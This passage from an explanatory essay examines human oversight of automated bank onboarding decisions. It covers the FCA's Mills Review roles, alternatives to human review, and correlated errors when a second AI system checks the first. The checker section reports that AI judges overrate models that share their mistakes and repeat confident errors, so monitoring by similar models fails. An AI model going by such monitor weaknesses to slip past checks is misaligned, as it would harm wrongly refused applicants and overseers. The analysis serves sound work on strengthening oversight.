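The FCA published the Mills Review on 6 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). Its author, Sheldon Mills, describes five roles that a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. The examples come from his list of risk and compliance tasks:

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Uses AI as a tool | Asks it to summarise a customer's file |
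| Collaborator | Plans and works together with AI | Builds a money-laundering case file with it |
| Consultant | Guides AI and decides on its recommendations | Sets the risk appetite while AI sorts alerts and proposes which to escalate |
| Approver | Authorises what AI has prepared | Approves a suspicious activity report that AI has researched and drafted |
| Observer | Monitors AI as it acts within set limits | Watches for declining performance while AI pursues investigations |

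Haddadi's bank would probably call its reviewer a consultant, because the software recommends and she decides. But if she confirms refusals in eleven seconds, she is at best an approver. The roles describe how firms divide the work, so an employee's job title does not determine which role they have.

Mills calls human oversight important but "not a simple safeguard", because it weakens when reviewers have too much work, lack information or trust the output too readily. He wants firms to specify what the person must do, what they see, when they can intervene, and how they record a challenge. He expects firms to automate routine, reversible actions and keep human approval or review for riskier ones.

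He also expects accountability to remain with people. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, named executives must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. Mills thinks this works well while people operate AI, collaborate with it or decide on its recommendations. It becomes harder to apply when people only approve what AI does, and once they only observe, a firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. He recommends that the FCA monitor this shift and clarify what counts as reasonable steps. In its own supervisory work, he advises the FCA to go no further than having people approve what AI does.

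Green and Mills both hold institutions responsible, but Green puts the burden of proof on a system's owner, who would have to show that people could oversee the system before it was used. Mills would generally let firms adopt AI under the existing rules, with the FCA adapting them as evidence accumulates. His approach avoids delaying useful systems, but any mistakes made in the meantime would harm applicants. His recommendations do not bind the FCA, whose board and executives decide whether to follow them.

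### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Even if a bank proved that its reviewers introduced as many errors as they corrected, there would still be three reasons to keep the reviewers. These reasons overlap with some of the roles that Crootof and colleagues identified.

Applicants may want someone to hear them. Green cites research in which people thought algorithmic decisions were less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. A review that Haddadi never sees cannot help with this, because she cannot mention that her passport picture is nine years old and may not know that a person was involved. To be heard, she needs contact with someone who can change the result.

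Someone should also be answerable for the decision. A reviewer who signs the file can answer to her manager or a financial supervisor, though not to an applicant who does not know she exists. But an executive can answer for thousands of decisions without reading each file, and has more power over the software. Making the reviewer answerable instead risks turning her into what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failures of a system she has little control over.

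Finally, a person can handle a case that nobody foresaw. An unseen reviewer can do this if the file contains the unusual fact, for example in a letter explaining why a refugee has no passport. Otherwise, the reviewer has to contact the applicant, and the review is no longer unseen.

These reasons mostly support reviewing refusals, since someone the bank accepts does not need a hearing. The EU's anti-money-laundering rule will require human intervention in acceptances too, where the case for it rests almost entirely on accuracy. This is a problem because wrong acceptances are rare, and people are particularly bad at spotting rare errors.

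### Alternatives for onboarding

**Full automation with strong appeal rights** is the most transparent arrangement, because the bank admits that software decides. Britain already allows it for many decisions. Green objects that people must seek a remedy after the harm has occurred, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. In the earlier example of 384 wrong refusals, appeals corrected 30. Even if ten times as many succeeded, 84 people would still be wrongly refused. A bank could strengthen appeals by letting applicants object with one tap in the app, assigning a new reviewer and promising an answer within a day.

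**Human review of uncertain cases only** directs attention to where it seems most useful, but it depends on the software flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. The EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still not hand the case to a person. It may also give a wrong decision a low uncertainty score. Suppose software makes 200 errors in 10,000 applications and refers 1,000 uncertain cases, which contain 120 of the errors. Even if reviewers corrected all 120, 80 errors would remain in the files they never saw. Haddadi's case, which the software did not mark as uncertain, could be one of them.

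Under **governance of thresholds with sampling**, people approve the rules and check a selection of results. This can correct a fault for thousands of applicants at once. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened and can miss a fault that affects a small group. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, and using the findings to change the system.

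**Mandatory tests of oversight before use** would apply Green's proposal to banks, for example with seeded cases. They would supplement the other arrangements. If a test showed that reviewers catch wrong sanctions matches but do not improve on fraud scores, the bank could reassign its staff accordingly. Someone would have to set the pass mark, and a supervisor should choose at least some of the cases, because a bank that writes its own test can make it easy.

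| | Wrong refusals it can correct | Wrong acceptances it can correct | Does the applicant get a hearing? | Enough for the EU's 2027 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation with appeals | Those that applicants contest | None | Yes, afterwards | Probably not |
| Review of uncertain cases | Those the software refers | Those the software refers | Only if the reviewer contacts her | Probably not for the other cases |
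| Thresholds and sampling | Recurring faults and sampled cases | Recurring faults and sampled cases | No | Only on the looser reading |
| Tests before use | Depends on the review that follows | Depends on the review that follows | No | Not alone |
| A second AI system | Errors the two systems do not share | Errors the two systems do not share | No | No |

A bank can usefully combine appeals with threshold governance, since appeals help applicants who know something is wrong, while governance can find faults that no applicant would notice.

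### A second AI system as checker

A second AI system could check every file for much less than a human reviewer would cost, and it would not tire. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first system.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models tended to overrate less accurate models when grading them, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models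 become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, their votes carry roughly as much information as this number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

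Ten judges, made by prompting each of five smaller models in two ways, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

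Suppose a bank's software and its AI checker are each wrong on 8% of 10,000 files. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 64 files. If shared errors were 7.7 times as common, both would be wrong on about 490 files, and the checker would miss roughly three-fifths of the software's 800 errors. The real figure for onboarding could be quite different, since Hossain and colleagues did not test identity or sanctions checks.

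If people review only the cases a model is uncertain about, its confident mistakes never reach them, and a second model of a different type may not catch those mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they spent more effort on the task. Some of these errors may have been cases where the human graders disagreed too.

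When firms' models share errors, several firms can also wrongly refuse the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected from random ranking. Some of them were presumably weak candidates, and a bank can accept more than a quarter of its applicants. But if several banks use similar models, a second one may refuse Haddadi for the same bad reason. Mills warns that shared models could also lead firms to withdraw from the same groups of customers at the same time.

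A checker is more likely to help if it uses different evidence from the first system. A simple program that compares birth dates would have caught Haddadi's false match, whereas a second language model reading the same summary might well have repeated it. The checker should also give its answer before it receives the first system's. The bank can send disagreements to a person, but it also needs experts to examine some of the files on which both systems agree, because both may have made the same error. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find such shared errors.

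People would then review fewer files, but they would still have to decide what counts as a correct answer in those examples, how many honest applicants the bank may turn away to stop one criminal, and whether an unfamiliar document is good enough. In Haddadi's case, someone would have to respond when she objects that two systems have made the same mistake.
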